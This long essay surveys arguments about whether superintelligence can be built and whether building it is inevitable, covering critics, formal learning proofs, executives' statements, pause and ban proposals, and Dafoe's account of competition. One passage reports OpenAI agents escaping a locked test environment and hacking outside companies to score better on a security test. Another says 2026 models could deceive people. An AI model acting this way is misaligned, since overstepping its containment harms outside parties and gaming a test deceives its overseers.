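Landgrebe and Smith use "complex system" to mean something like the weather or the stock market. Its parts change, its boundary with its surroundings shifts, and tiny initial differences grow large. Landgrebe and Smith argue that new mathematics won't make such systems predictable, since that would take a discovery more far-reaching than calculus. They have since repeated the general point in *Reality cannot be turned into mathematics*.

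The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023), who reviewed the book, replies that emulation might mean two things. No model can forecast exactly when and where a particular hurricane now at sea will make landfall, but models can produce realistic hurricanes. Similarly, it may be impossible to copy one person's brain so closely that the copy always does what the person would do, but building something with human-level intelligence doesn't require such a copy.

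Landgrebe and Smith might answer that intelligence depends on the brain's full complexity. Simon says this isn't obvious, and that digital systems can be complex in the same ways. For example, a neural network's internal settings keep changing during training, and the network can be close to chaotic.

Landgrebe and Smith also argue that people can cope with a world full of complex systems but software can't, because it relies on approximate models. In his review of their book, Simon asks whether people really cope with hurricanes and market crashes. If they do, they do it with the help of flawed approximations, so those are enough. If they don't, a machine doesn't need to either. He ends by saying that he is still afraid, a reply to the book's subtitle, *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*.

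In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), the computer scientist William Rapaport disputes the fourth step. Landgrebe and Smith write that complex systems don't fit "any known type of mathematical model", but Rapaport says this shows only that the task is impossible in practice with current techniques. He points out that the complex-systems specialists they cite contradict them by describing such systems as algorithmic. He also thinks they demand unnecessary perfection. They say a self-driving car should be as reliable as a mathematical proof, while Rapaport would compare its accidents with those of human drivers.

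In 2026, the second step looks weakest. AI companies trained networks on enormous amounts of text and other data, without emulating the brain or using a predictive model of a human being. Landgrebe and Smith did consider machine learning, but argued that it couldn't master conversation because conversation is too changeable for any set of examples to be adequate. People now talk to chatbots every day about subjects nobody planned for. The chatbots make mistakes, but the conversations work well enough that it is hard to keep believing that this was impossible.

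### A theorem about learning

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, the cognitive scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) offered a mathematical proof aimed at machine learning. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to train a program to behave like a person. Dr. Ingenia can draw perfect samples, each pairing a situation with something a human might do in it, and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. A suitable program is certain to exist, so the engineer only has to find it.

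The program doesn't even have to be good. Suppose that in a situation s, people might respond in any of the ways in the set B_s, out of a larger set B of possible responses. Then the program A must satisfy

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

where n measures how long a description the situation needs and ε(n) is a small margin. If 10 of 1,000 possible responses are humanlike, random guessing succeeds 1% of the time, and Dr. Ingenia's program has to do slightly better. The method may even fail most of the time, as long as its chance of finding such a program isn't negligible.

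Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that even this is intractable, meaning that the work needed grows disproportionately as situations get more complicated. For example, if the work doubled with each extra binary digit in the description of a situation, a 100-digit description would take about 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second.

The argument is by contradiction and uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver gets samples and a promise that either some short, efficient program predicts them perfectly, or no short program predicts them noticeably better than a coin toss. Another researcher had already shown that deciding which is true is intractable. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, anyone could run it on the puzzle's samples and test the resulting program on fresh ones. If the program beat chance, the answer would be "perfect", and if not, "chance". A fast learning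 method would therefore solve a puzzle that has no fast solution, so no such method can exist.

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy found a gap in the proof by van Rooij and colleagues, which he described in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), a reply that later appeared in the same journal. They introduce the problem using samples of human behaviour, but their proof allows samples from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, including one designed to be unpredictable, such as a cryptographic code. The proof therefore shows that no method can quickly learn every possible pattern, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. It leaves open whether some method can learn the patterns in human behaviour.

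Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. Chess players' moves obey the rules of chess, and people rarely produce strings of random letters. Guerzhoy shows how much the proof leaves out by replacing "human behaviour" with the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known collection used to train and test image recognition. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would imply that learning to classify the photographs is intractable, even though engineers managed it more than a decade ago. It would also imply that learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones is intractable.

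Someone might repair the proof, but Guerzhoy thinks it would be very hard. They would need a precise mathematical definition of humanlike behaviour. They would also have to show that no built-in assumption could make the learning easier, the way some network designs suit photographs. He doesn't claim to have proved the opposite, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved human-level AI inevitable.

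In a later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) adds a difficulty for anyone who thinks that no physical process could tractably produce a being with human-level language. Evolution did produce such beings. On the doubter's view, either that was an astronomically unlikely accident or there is something wrong with P ≠ NP, mathematicians' widely held but unproven assumption that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Guerzhoy would sooner doubt the assumption. Shulman and Bostrom's warning about evolution applies here too, since anyone looking back at evolution would see that it had succeeded, however unlikely that was. But a doubter who relies on this warning has to believe in an extraordinary piece of luck.

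Even if the theorem were repaired, it would be about whether machines can imitate people. Dr. Ingenia fails if the program doesn't respond as people would, but a superintelligence needn't respond that way. The best chess programs win with moves that no grandmaster would consider. A proof that machines can't imitate us would be important for psychology, which is what van Rooij and colleagues mostly care about, but it would leave open whether machines could outperform us.

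Some doubters also say that anyone who calls human-level AI inevitable must prove that a workable procedure for building it exists and that they have it. That is too much to ask of someone making a forecast. In 1900, a person who didn't know how to build an aeroplane could still reasonably have expected somebody to build one. But the demand is fair for people who use "inevitable" to mean certain, and none of them can meet it.

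### "More intelligent" at what?

Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, doubts that intelligence is a single quantity that machines could have more of. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on his blog The Technium, he lists five assumptions behind the fear of superhuman AI and answers each with a counterclaim he calls a "heresy". The last column of the table shows whether the shaping argument needs each assumption.

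| The assumption | Kelly's heresy | Does the shaping argument need it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI is already getting smarter than us, at an exponential rate | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless | No. Machines only have to outdo people at the tasks that matter |
| We will make AI into a general-purpose intelligence like our own | Humans don't have general-purpose minds, and AIs won't either | No. A collection of specialised systems would do |
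| We can make human intelligence in silicon | Cost will limit the emulation of human thinking | No. The machines needn't think like people |
| Intelligence can expand without limit | No dimension of intelligence is infinite | No. The limits only have to be well above the human level |
| Superintelligence can solve most of our problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress | Partly. If progress mostly waits for experiments, superintelligence will change less, or change it more slowly |

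Kelly is right that intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, and nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus on one scale. But people can compare two minds without a single scale if one of them is better at everything. An athlete who beats another in all ten events of the decathlon is the better decathlete under any sensible scoring system. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence works in much the same way, since it doesn't require anyone to combine scores for different abilities.

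Kelly's better objection is that no single machine will ever outdo people at everything, because every design involves trade-offs. A Swiss Army knife does many things, but none of them very well. He says industrial machines as a class are faster and stronger than people, but no one machine beats the average person at everything that person does.

This may be true of minds as well, though a company could put many specialised systems behind one screen and send each question to the right one. Whether one system can do everything matters less than it seems to. The industrial revolution transformed the world without a machine that could do everything, and people still had to decide how long children could work in the factories. If specialised AI systems together became better than people at science, persuasion, war and business, deciding who controls them would be just as urgent as if one system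 did it all.

Kelly also asks why humans couldn't already be at the maximum level of intelligence. His own examples make that unlikely, at least across the board, since he calls a pocket calculator a genius at maths and says Google's memory is beyond ours. His claim that there is "zero evidence" of exponential growth in what AI can do has aged worse than the rest of his essay, because METR's time horizons are now evidence of it.

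An article in the magazine Persuasion, written against a proposed treaty to ban superintelligence, goes further than Kelly and calls intelligence a subjective judgement like beauty or virtue. It points out that lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions, so a machine that passes the exam may be no use as a lawyer. That is a good reason to distrust many tests. But whether a machine can break into a bank's computers is a matter of fact, and it has more serious consequences than most judgements of beauty.

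The same author thinks there is nothing new about programs that write programs. Programmers once wrote in assembly language, which spells out a computer's individual operations, and then in languages like Fortran, which other programs translated for them. On this view, giving an AI instructions in English is just the end of that development. The comparison works for translation, but a translating program doesn't decide what to build, whereas AI agents have begun to do some of the research that determines how the next model will work.

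*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) states the complaint about definitions mathematically. It defines human-level AI only relative to a set of tasks, a weighting of those tasks, and a resource budget, and it shows that small changes in the weighting can change whether a system qualifies. It also proves that no computable procedure can correctly certify in every case whether a system qualifies. It concludes that strong claims about AGI are undefined unless they specify the tasks, weighting, and budget.

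The remedy is to supply them, as Genewein and colleagues do by imagining a team of experts that a superintelligence has to beat. The result about certification rules out any scheme in which an AI improves itself only after proving that the new version qualifies. AI companies instead test a new model and release it if it does better on the tests, much as employers hire people whose abilities nobody could certify.

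### Dead ends

More moderate doubters accept that humans might build superintelligence one day but think the current approach won't produce it. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* argues that neural networks are the wrong architecture, and *Over the Edge of Chaos?* (2026) suggests that excess complexity may limit how far companies can scale up AI.

Guerzhoy sorted many objections to language models by what a critic would have to prove. Some critics think that no computer could produce human-level language, and others that a computer would take too long to do it. A third group thinks these networks can't represent what is needed, and a fourth that they could represent it but can't learn it from a feasible amount of data. Guerzhoy found that a surprising number of objections belong in the last group, including some that sound much stronger. In 2022, for instance, the AI researcher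 Yann LeCun argued that a capable AI needs a "world model", an internal picture of how the world works. Large enough neural networks can in principle represent almost anything, so Guerzhoy thinks the question is whether they can learn such a model from text.

Guerzhoy reads the phrase "stochastic parrots", from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues, as likening language models to n-gram models, an old method that chooses each word by how often it has followed the previous few words. An n-gram model that looks back a fixed number of words can't add two arbitrary whole numbers, however much text it has seen. If today's systems were like that, there would be a fixed limit on what they could do.

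By December 2026, neural networks had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, and the best agents could finish software tasks that take a person about a week. Nothing resembling an n-gram model could do either. Doubters who said such networks would never produce original mathematics were wrong. Those who said predicting text wouldn't be enough by itself may have been right, because companies have added a great deal to it, including reinforcement learning and programs that check answers. The remaining gaps are in reliability and in judging which research is worth doing, and nobody knows whether the same methods will close them.

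If current methods can't produce superintelligence, that will change when we should expect it. Dreyfus was right in 1972 about the limits of rule-based AI, and researchers eventually changed methods. Another such change might take a few years or many decades. That delay would be a serious setback for anyone who predicts superintelligence in 2027, but it wouldn't be much evidence that superintelligence will never arrive.

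It also doesn't mean much that nobody has proved human-level AI possible. The Wright brothers flew without waiting for a proof that flight was possible. Guerzhoy expects that if anyone ever demonstrates a human-level language system, it will be before anyone proves that one can exist.

### What doubters think people should do instead

Most doubters think AI needs attention but that people are attending to the wrong things. Van Rooij and colleagues complain that AI systems replace workers only by relying on many more who are hidden, badly paid and badly treated, and that mistaking these systems for minds gives people an impoverished picture of themselves. They also object that large technology companies dominate how people talk about AI. Landgrebe and Smith worry that, if they are right, a significant fraction of the funding for AI research may be wasted. They are enthusiastic about narrower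 uses of AI, and tell readers who fear a machine dictator to relax.

The Persuasion article argues that frightening stories drown out sober discussion, and that a ban could block useful tools. The same AI that could help someone design a deadly virus might help others design a vaccine quickly. But the article also calls it a priority to have independent experts who can monitor, test and approve at least the more powerful systems. Many people who fear superintelligence ask for the same thing. A government that appointed such experts to deal with fraud, hacking and dangerous biology would also have the inspectors it needed if the doubters turned out to be wrong.

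Much policy doesn't depend on whether superintelligence can be built, but some work only makes sense if it can, such as research on controlling machines far more capable than people. Doubters will think the money for such work would be better spent on the workers who label data, or on fighting malaria.

### How sure a doubter has to be

Only the arguments that superintelligence can never be built could cancel the duty to shape it, and people may feel more confident in those arguments than they should. The complaint about definitions doesn't make dangerous machines less likely, and the complaint about current methods only changes when we should expect superintelligence.

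Landgrebe and Smith's first step is nearly true by definition, which leaves four that need defending. Someone who is 90% sure of each, and treats them as independent, should be only about 66% sure that all four are true. That leaves a 34% chance that the argument fails, but superintelligence might not arrive even then, because the conclusion might be true for some other reason or people might choose not to build it. Suppose this person puts the chance of superintelligence in that case at one in five. Their overall chance of superintelligence is then about 7%. To bring it down to one in a thousand, they would have to be almost 99.9% sure of each of the four steps.

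Very few philosophical arguments deserve that much confidence. Even a formal proof can fall short, because someone has to connect the mathematics to the world, and Guerzhoy found the gap in the theorem about learning at that step. How small a chance people can safely ignore depends on what is at stake and how much preparation requires. Chalmers thought even a small chance made the question worth some thought. That is a modest duty, and these arguments give little reason to reject it.

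Landgrebe and Smith compare human-level AI to a perpetual motion machine. If the comparison held, we would have no duty to shape AI, just as no government prepares for the social effects of perpetual motion. But physicists who rule out perpetual motion have no counterexample to explain, because nobody has ever found such a machine in nature. Human-level intelligence already exists in human brains, which Landgrebe and Smith agree obey the laws of physics. Doubters therefore have to explain why engineers could never build something that nature produces, though perhaps engineers never could.

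Doubters could make their case easier to test by naming an achievement that would change their minds. Landgrebe and Smith come close, because a machine with the general abilities of a crow would refute them. Van Rooij and colleagues make their own case harder to test, since they hold that anyone who finds an AI very humanlike hasn't tested it critically enough.

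## People who say it can be built but need not be

Some people think, contrary to the doubters, that humans could build superintelligence, perhaps within a few years. They disagree with Vinge because they think humans can choose not to build it. Most of them also think superintelligence would be extremely dangerous, so they want people not to build it, or at least to wait.

In July 2025 the journalist Garrison Lovely argued in The Guardian that human-level AI isn't inevitable. He quoted Sam Altman's 2019 remark that "Technology happens because it is possible", which Altman meant as a paraphrase of Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the making of the atomic bomb. He also quoted the manifesto of the effective accelerationists, a Silicon Valley movement whose members want technology to advance as fast as it can and claim that AGI follows from the second law of thermodynamics. Lovely replied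 that technology comes from deliberate human choices, and that although many powerful forces influence those choices, people have redirected such forces before.

But people can choose freely and still be predictable. Nobody forces shops to open on the last Saturday before Christmas, but anyone can predict that they will. So Lovely has a good answer to people who think physics or history makes superintelligence inevitable, but he also needs to show that decision-makers might realistically choose otherwise.

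In *The choice before us*, the closing chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre calls the inevitability of superintelligence "a choice masquerading as fate". He proposes hard global limits that would keep AI's general capability at about the human level. Companies could still sell AI for medicine, research and dull work, and people could decide to go further later, after strong safety guarantees and a worldwide discussion. He thinks these limits would take less international cooperation than one might expect.

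A limit at the human level may be hard to define, though. Genewein and colleagues count millions of cooperating copies of an AI as one system, and Chalmers thought that a human-level mind running on much faster hardware could be far beyond us. On these views, a company could get something close to superintelligence by running many copies of a human-level AI or by running one much faster. Aguirre's limits would therefore have to cover how many copies a company runs and how fast, as well as how capable each one is.

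### How few companies can do it

Borretti gives the most concrete answer to who could decide not to build superintelligent AI. By Borretti's count, two companies in the same city are pushing the frontier, and each small advance costs them hundreds of billions of dollars. So few people can do the work that they keep moving between the same employers, which have adopted the same methods at about the same times. Only the United States and China are in the race. Nuclear weapons were more plausibly inevitable, since even North Korea built them, and Sweden, Switzerland and Indonesia all once wanted them.

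In 2023 OpenAI's leaders said stopping would be difficult partly because the number of builders was growing. If Borretti's count is right, the number at the very front has since shrunk. But Amodei still wrote in November of "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI". Both may be right, because several companies can follow some way behind the two at the front. The time a government would gain by stopping those two depends on how far behind the others are.

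The concentration may also be temporary. Suppose superintelligence would cost $100 billion to build today. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work falls at least fourfold a year, so within about five years the price would be $100 million, which many companies could afford. But most of that fall comes from better algorithms, and a ban could cover much of the research that produces them. If only hardware kept improving, at 1.5 times a year, the same fall would take 17 years. A ban on building the largest systems might therefore work for a few years, while there are only a handful of companies to watch. A ban that also covered research on algorithms might work for much longer, but it would be harder to enforce because that research is much easier to hide than a data centre.

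Borretti adds that the companies have little political power to resist regulation, which is doubtful. In his January essay, Amodei wrote that AI data centres already account for a substantial part of American economic growth. He complained that American policymakers had largely rejected even export controls on chips and modest regulation because there was so much money to be made. Governments can easily find two companies, but they may not want to restrain them.

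Borretti points out that rich countries often restrain useful things, making houses slow and expensive to build and nuclear power "effectively illegal everywhere". The nuclear claim is an exaggeration, since France gets most of its electricity from reactors. But it's fair to say that a society that can delay a block of flats for years because neighbours object can also delay a data centre.

Borretti disputes the claim that superintelligence is too valuable for anyone to pass up, arguing that humans would lose control of the machines and of the economy, and so wouldn't receive the value. If so, humanity has a good reason to refuse. But a company may still expect to make a fortune first, so the argument is less likely to change what companies do. Borretti is more persuasive against people who call superintelligence our destiny. The trends they cite could equally lead to enhanced humans, or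 to copies of human minds running on computers, and these futures can't all be destiny.

### Who gains from calling it inevitable

Other critics ask why the belief that AGI is inevitable is so common. O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, describes a "manufacture of inevitability" in which investors fund AGI because it seems near, young researchers follow the funding, and governments delay regulation for fear of handicapping their own companies. This leaves other kinds of AI short of people and money. The prediction may then come true because it attracted these resources, even if it was inaccurate when first made. O'Sullivan interprets executives' claim that nobody can stop progress as meaning "you can't stop us".

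O'Sullivan also notes that since at least the mid-twentieth century, people have repeatedly predicted human-level AI in a couple of decades. Such a date is near enough to justify investment but too far away for anyone to be held accountable for the prediction. This is a fair complaint about most of that history, but it doesn't apply well in 2026, because people who forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 will be held accountable very soon.

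The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues that talk of AGI gives AI a "veneer of inevitability" by suggesting that if one company doesn't achieve it, another will. It says this gives companies a reason to keep raising money and governments an excuse to do nothing about the AI that already affects people. AI Now compares this with the 1980s, when the Reagan administration, anxious about Japan, spent a billion dollars on a computing programme that failed to meet its own goals. The comparison was more convincing before 2026. AI Now cited a survey in which 76% of AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI, but AI has since proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians for more than a century.

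In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) studies how the heads of two AI companies write about the future, using an essay by Altman and one by Amodei from the autumn of 2024. Barkett finds the same four moves in both:

- The author denies being a prophet and then prophesies. Amodei wrote that he was put off by AI leaders who talk like prophets, and went on to predict a doubling of the human lifespan.
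- The author presents AI as the next stage of history. Altman went from the Stone Age through the Agricultural and Industrial Ages to the "Intelligence Age", and summed up decades of disputed research and investment as "deep learning worked".
- The author admits to risks in a way that doesn't alter the forecast. Altman conceded in one sentence that the story would not be entirely positive, and said in the same sentence that the upside was tremendous.
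- The author describes a future that nobody can reach without companies like his, but hardly mentions that he runs one. Amodei's essay is about ten thousand words long and names Anthropic twice.

Since the two men are competitors with different styles, Barkett concludes that these habits come at least partly from the position they hold. That is plausible, though two essays are a small sample. Barkett accepts that imitation or shared market pressure may explain some of the similarity, and doesn't claim to know whether the essays persuaded anyone.

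The charge of inevitability fits Altman better than Amodei. For Amodei, Barkett relies most on a passage about democracy and the rule of law, which says humanity was heading there "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". Even Altman wrote that the path is paved with "human will" as well as computing power and energy.

In *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), Oldenburg and Papyshev concluded that three camps in the AI debate all treat AI's course as predetermined. They compared a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen with texts from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligence would kill everyone, and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies the harm that AI does now. Their own evidence doesn't really support their conclusion. They report that MIRI wants governments to be able to halt AI development and that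 DAIR defends the right to refuse harmful technology, and neither demand makes sense if the course is fixed.

Even where the critics are right about motives, the prediction may still be true. An umbrella seller has an interest in forecasting rain, but it may rain anyway. If the seller would forecast rain whatever the weather, listeners learn nothing from the forecast and should rely on what they already believed and on the sky. In the same way, it's reasonable to ignore an executive's bare assertion that superintelligence is coming, but METR's measurements and Chalmers's arguments don't depend on the executive's honesty. The idea also didn't start with companies that stood to profit from it, since Good and Vinge were writing about it decades before OpenAI existed. Critics can have interests too. The Hoover Institution notes that Lovely has a book coming out about the AI industry's race "to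 replace us" and how to stop it.

Criticizing the claim that someone will build superintelligence can affect whether it is true because, as Fisher and Severini warned, believing the claim can help make it true. If companies and countries are building superintelligence mainly because each expects the others to, the claim is true only as long as they believe it, and persuading them otherwise would make it false. But if they are building it for profit or military advantage, they would carry on whatever they believed about each other.

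O'Sullivan thinks that, whether or not superintelligence ever arrives, the important question is who gets to decide. He proposes that developers show their systems are safe before deploying them, and that countries agree to limit the most dangerous research. People who fear extinction ask for much the same measures, although he blames their fears for distracting governments from present harms.

### What AI executives have said since January

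In January, Amodei called even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable", so his later change of view is the most interesting test of the claim that nobody can slow AI down. He had expected authoritarian countries to carry on, partly because of "the lack of any meaningful enforcement mechanism".

People can do something about the lack of an enforcement mechanism. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to get a better score on a security test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause model training, and that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". A week later employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist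 signed it, and by early August Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures.

The signers wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a count from the day of publication, when nearly 10% of Anthropic's employees, about 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

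Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter was far too soft. He said some experts put the chance that AI destroys civilisation at 2 to 20% and others at more than 90%, and that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, someone would close it immediately. Mowshowitz defended the vague wording because it let people sign even if they agreed only that the world needs the option of slowing down. That is probably why so many signed, but it also makes the signatures weak evidence that those people would support an actual slowdown.

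In September Amodei asked for one. His plan had three parts:

- AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to this alone.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast unchecked progress can go, with help from their governments where the law gets in the way.
- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

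He also explained that he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too simple to teach anyone much about the dangers of later ones. Studying them would have been like doing experiments on bacteria to understand human psychology. By 2026 the models could deceive people and attack computers, and researchers could learn a great deal from them if they had more time.

The delays in Amodei's two positions are closer in length than they sound. The slight slowdown he allowed for in January relied on chip controls that might gain democracies a few years, and in September he hoped for "even an extra year or two". AI now improves so quickly that a year or two is a long time. If the length of task that AI can finish doubles every 3.6 months, a one-year delay would mean that the best AI at any given date could finish tasks only a tenth as long as it otherwise could, and a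 two-year delay would mean a hundredth. Either delay would be a substantial slowdown, which he called untenable in January.

Other company heads, including Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, quickly joined Altman in supporting the call, but governments mostly did not. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's development. This partly supports Amodei's January prediction that governments would be the obstacle. However, he was asking China to cooperate while continuing to deny it advanced chips, so its refusal is weak evidence of how it would respond to a more even-handed offer.

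The call also came after Anthropic had confidentially filed draft paperwork to sell shares to the public, as Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out. A suspicious reader could see the essay as advertising, though a company about to sell shares doesn't obviously benefit from telling investors that its product should improve more slowly.

In November Amodei proposed laws that include speed limits to keep AI from completely taking over its own improvement. He still thought a stop was infeasible, but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. After about eight months, he had abandoned his view that a substantial slowdown was untenable, so his view on a stop may change too.

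Meta's leaders have changed their position less clearly. In July its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the defining question "isn't whether superintelligence will exist, but who will have access to it", according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026). Platformer observed that the policies in Zuckerberg's August essay, such as faster approval of data centres and fewer restrictions on training data, match Meta's commercial interests.

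In his post of 22 November, Alexandr Wang called it "lazy thinking" to assume that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only task is to make it safe. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him as saying it is hard to imagine humans keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. The next day, according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he added that "this path is not inevitable" and that leadership matters more than ever.

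It isn't clear how much Wang meant to deny. By "this path" he may have meant a world in which AI improves itself without limits and people hand society over to it. Somebody could reject that world and still expect superintelligence, as Wang seems to. Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician quoted by Common Dreams, pointed out that Wang didn't say that Meta would slow down or that governments should intervene. Fithian proposed that companies stop training new frontier models immediately and that the halt be made international through negotiation with China. Wang mentioned that Meta had delayed a model for months, and that Zuckerberg wants every company to spend most of its computing power on customers instead of on AI that improves itself. That would probably be a smaller sacrifice for Meta than for the companies ahead of it.

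### Pauses, conditional bans and permanent bans

Critics of inevitability often get lumped together as people who want to ban AI, but they want quite different things.

| Proposal | What it would restrict | When the restriction would end |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | After at least six months |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Nothing yet. Governments would develop the tools for a slowdown | No restriction to end |
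| Amodei's plan, September 2026 | The speed at which companies improve their models | No date. Safety work has to keep up |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | When there is a scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support |
| Aguirre's limits, 2025 | AGI and superintelligence | When there are strong safety guarantees and a global discussion has approved it |
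| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 (pause) | Advanced AI development | When a federal regulator has rules and a way to review models |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 (ban) | Developing or deploying superintelligence | Never |

A pause could succeed completely without affecting the claim that someone will eventually build superintelligence. It would at most make a forecast of a specific date, such as 2027, wrong.

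Supporters of a conditional ban assume that people can prevent superintelligence until the condition is met, so they can't consistently call it unstoppable. They can still believe that someone will eventually build it, because the condition may one day be met. The best-known proposal of this kind is the Statement on Superintelligence, whose signers include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It calls for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". A signer who thinks scientists need five years to make it safe is in effect asking for a five-year pause, while one who thinks they never will is asking for a permanent ban.

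Only a permanent ban that worked would disprove the claim that superintelligence will eventually be built. Borretti wants one, as do Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September. Their proposal goes further than that of the scientists Sanders cites. The moratorium on new AI data centres that Bernie Sanders's Senate office (2026) drafted in March included the conditional wording of the Statement on Superintelligence. The September announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, has no such condition, and the Act would also direct the United States to seek agreements that prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world.

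Sanders and Casar would also forbid much more than superintelligence as Bostrom defines it. According to the official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban covers any AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A system that only matches people is human-level AI, and a prosecutor could argue that today's best models already qualify. The ban also covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which is closer to what most supporters fear. Under the broader definition, the Act might forbid the same systems that companies could develop after its temporary pause ends.

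As of December 2026 the Act has not become law. Sanders has urged the incoming Democratic majority in Congress to pass it, but Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. If it became law, a later Congress could still repeal it, so "permanent" would mean only that it has no end date.

A conditional ban poses a problem because scientists have to learn how to make superintelligence safe without building it. As Amodei's remark about bacteria suggests, if governments had frozen AI at its 2023 level, researchers might never have seen the behaviour they most needed to study. The signers could reply that the models of 2026 have changed this, and Amodei would presumably agree, since he calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If they are right, governments could ban anything more capable today and researchers would still have years of useful work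 on existing models. It is less certain that this work could ever produce a consensus that superintelligence is safe, because researchers would have studied only systems much weaker than the one they had to approve.

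## Whether rivals can hold back from a useful technology

A ban on superintelligence will fail if one capable country or company ignores it, and Vinge thought competition guaranteed that one would. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, has given a fuller account of how competition undermines restraint. Past attempts to hold back from useful technologies are the best evidence of how often this happens.

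### How competition pushes people through the door

Critics of technological determinism say that technology only opens a door, and that people decide whether to walk through it. Dafoe, who wrote his doctoral thesis on determinism, agrees that technology opens the door, but he told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

On his account, each group can at first ignore a new technology or play with it. Then one group uses it in a way that makes the group richer or stronger. Sooner or later that group puts pressure on its neighbours, who have to adopt the technology or lose land, money and people to those who did. In the end nearly everyone left is using the technology, although nobody decided that everyone should.

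Dafoe describes selection at several levels. A person's ideas may determine what that person builds, but a whole way of living needs resources to spread, so it faces economic competition and, given enough time, war. This selection works even if wars are rare, because rulers anticipate them. Governments imagine losing a war and buy weapons beforehand, much as aircraft designers test wings in a wind tunnel instead of crashing planes.

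Dafoe's main example is Japan. By his account, the Tokugawa shoguns gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until people forgot how. This lasted roughly 200 years. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived in steamships that moved upwind without sails. He showed what his cannon could do to the shore and handed over white flags so that the Japanese could signal him to stop. When they asked whether he would return with his ships, he said he would bring more. After fifteen years of upheaval, a new government sent people abroad to learn everything they could about Western industry. Dafoe says Japan had made a real choice, but it lasted only as long as the West left the country alone.

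Historians would qualify this account. Smith's *Five Myths About Early Modern Japan* calls the story of Perry opening an isolated country a myth. Dutch and Chinese merchants traded at Nagasaki throughout the period, and villagers kept guns to hunt and to scare animals off their crops, so Japan gave up less than Dafoe's summary suggests. Dafoe's argument still holds, since it requires only that Japan fell too far behind to refuse Perry. But Japan is a single case, which he picked because it was unusually clear-cut.

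Anyone who wants to prevent superintelligence would be delighted with a delay of two hundred years. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, suggested that Japan got that long because it was an island, and would have had much less freedom on the steppes of Asia. Under this mechanism, a country that abstains will eventually face pressure, but geography or luck determines when. With AI the pressure might come very quickly, because rivals can attack over the internet and models improve a great deal in a year.

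### The historians' objection

Most historians and sociologists of technology reject determinism. These scholars, called constructivists, study the letters, meetings and failed prototypes behind particular inventions. They find that people with interests and ideas made the decisions, and that many attempts led nowhere. Early bicycle makers had several competing ideas of what a bicycle was, and nothing guaranteed the one we ended up with.

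Managers who say that competition leaves them no choice are also saying that they shouldn't be blamed. O'Sullivan criticizes AI executives on similar grounds.

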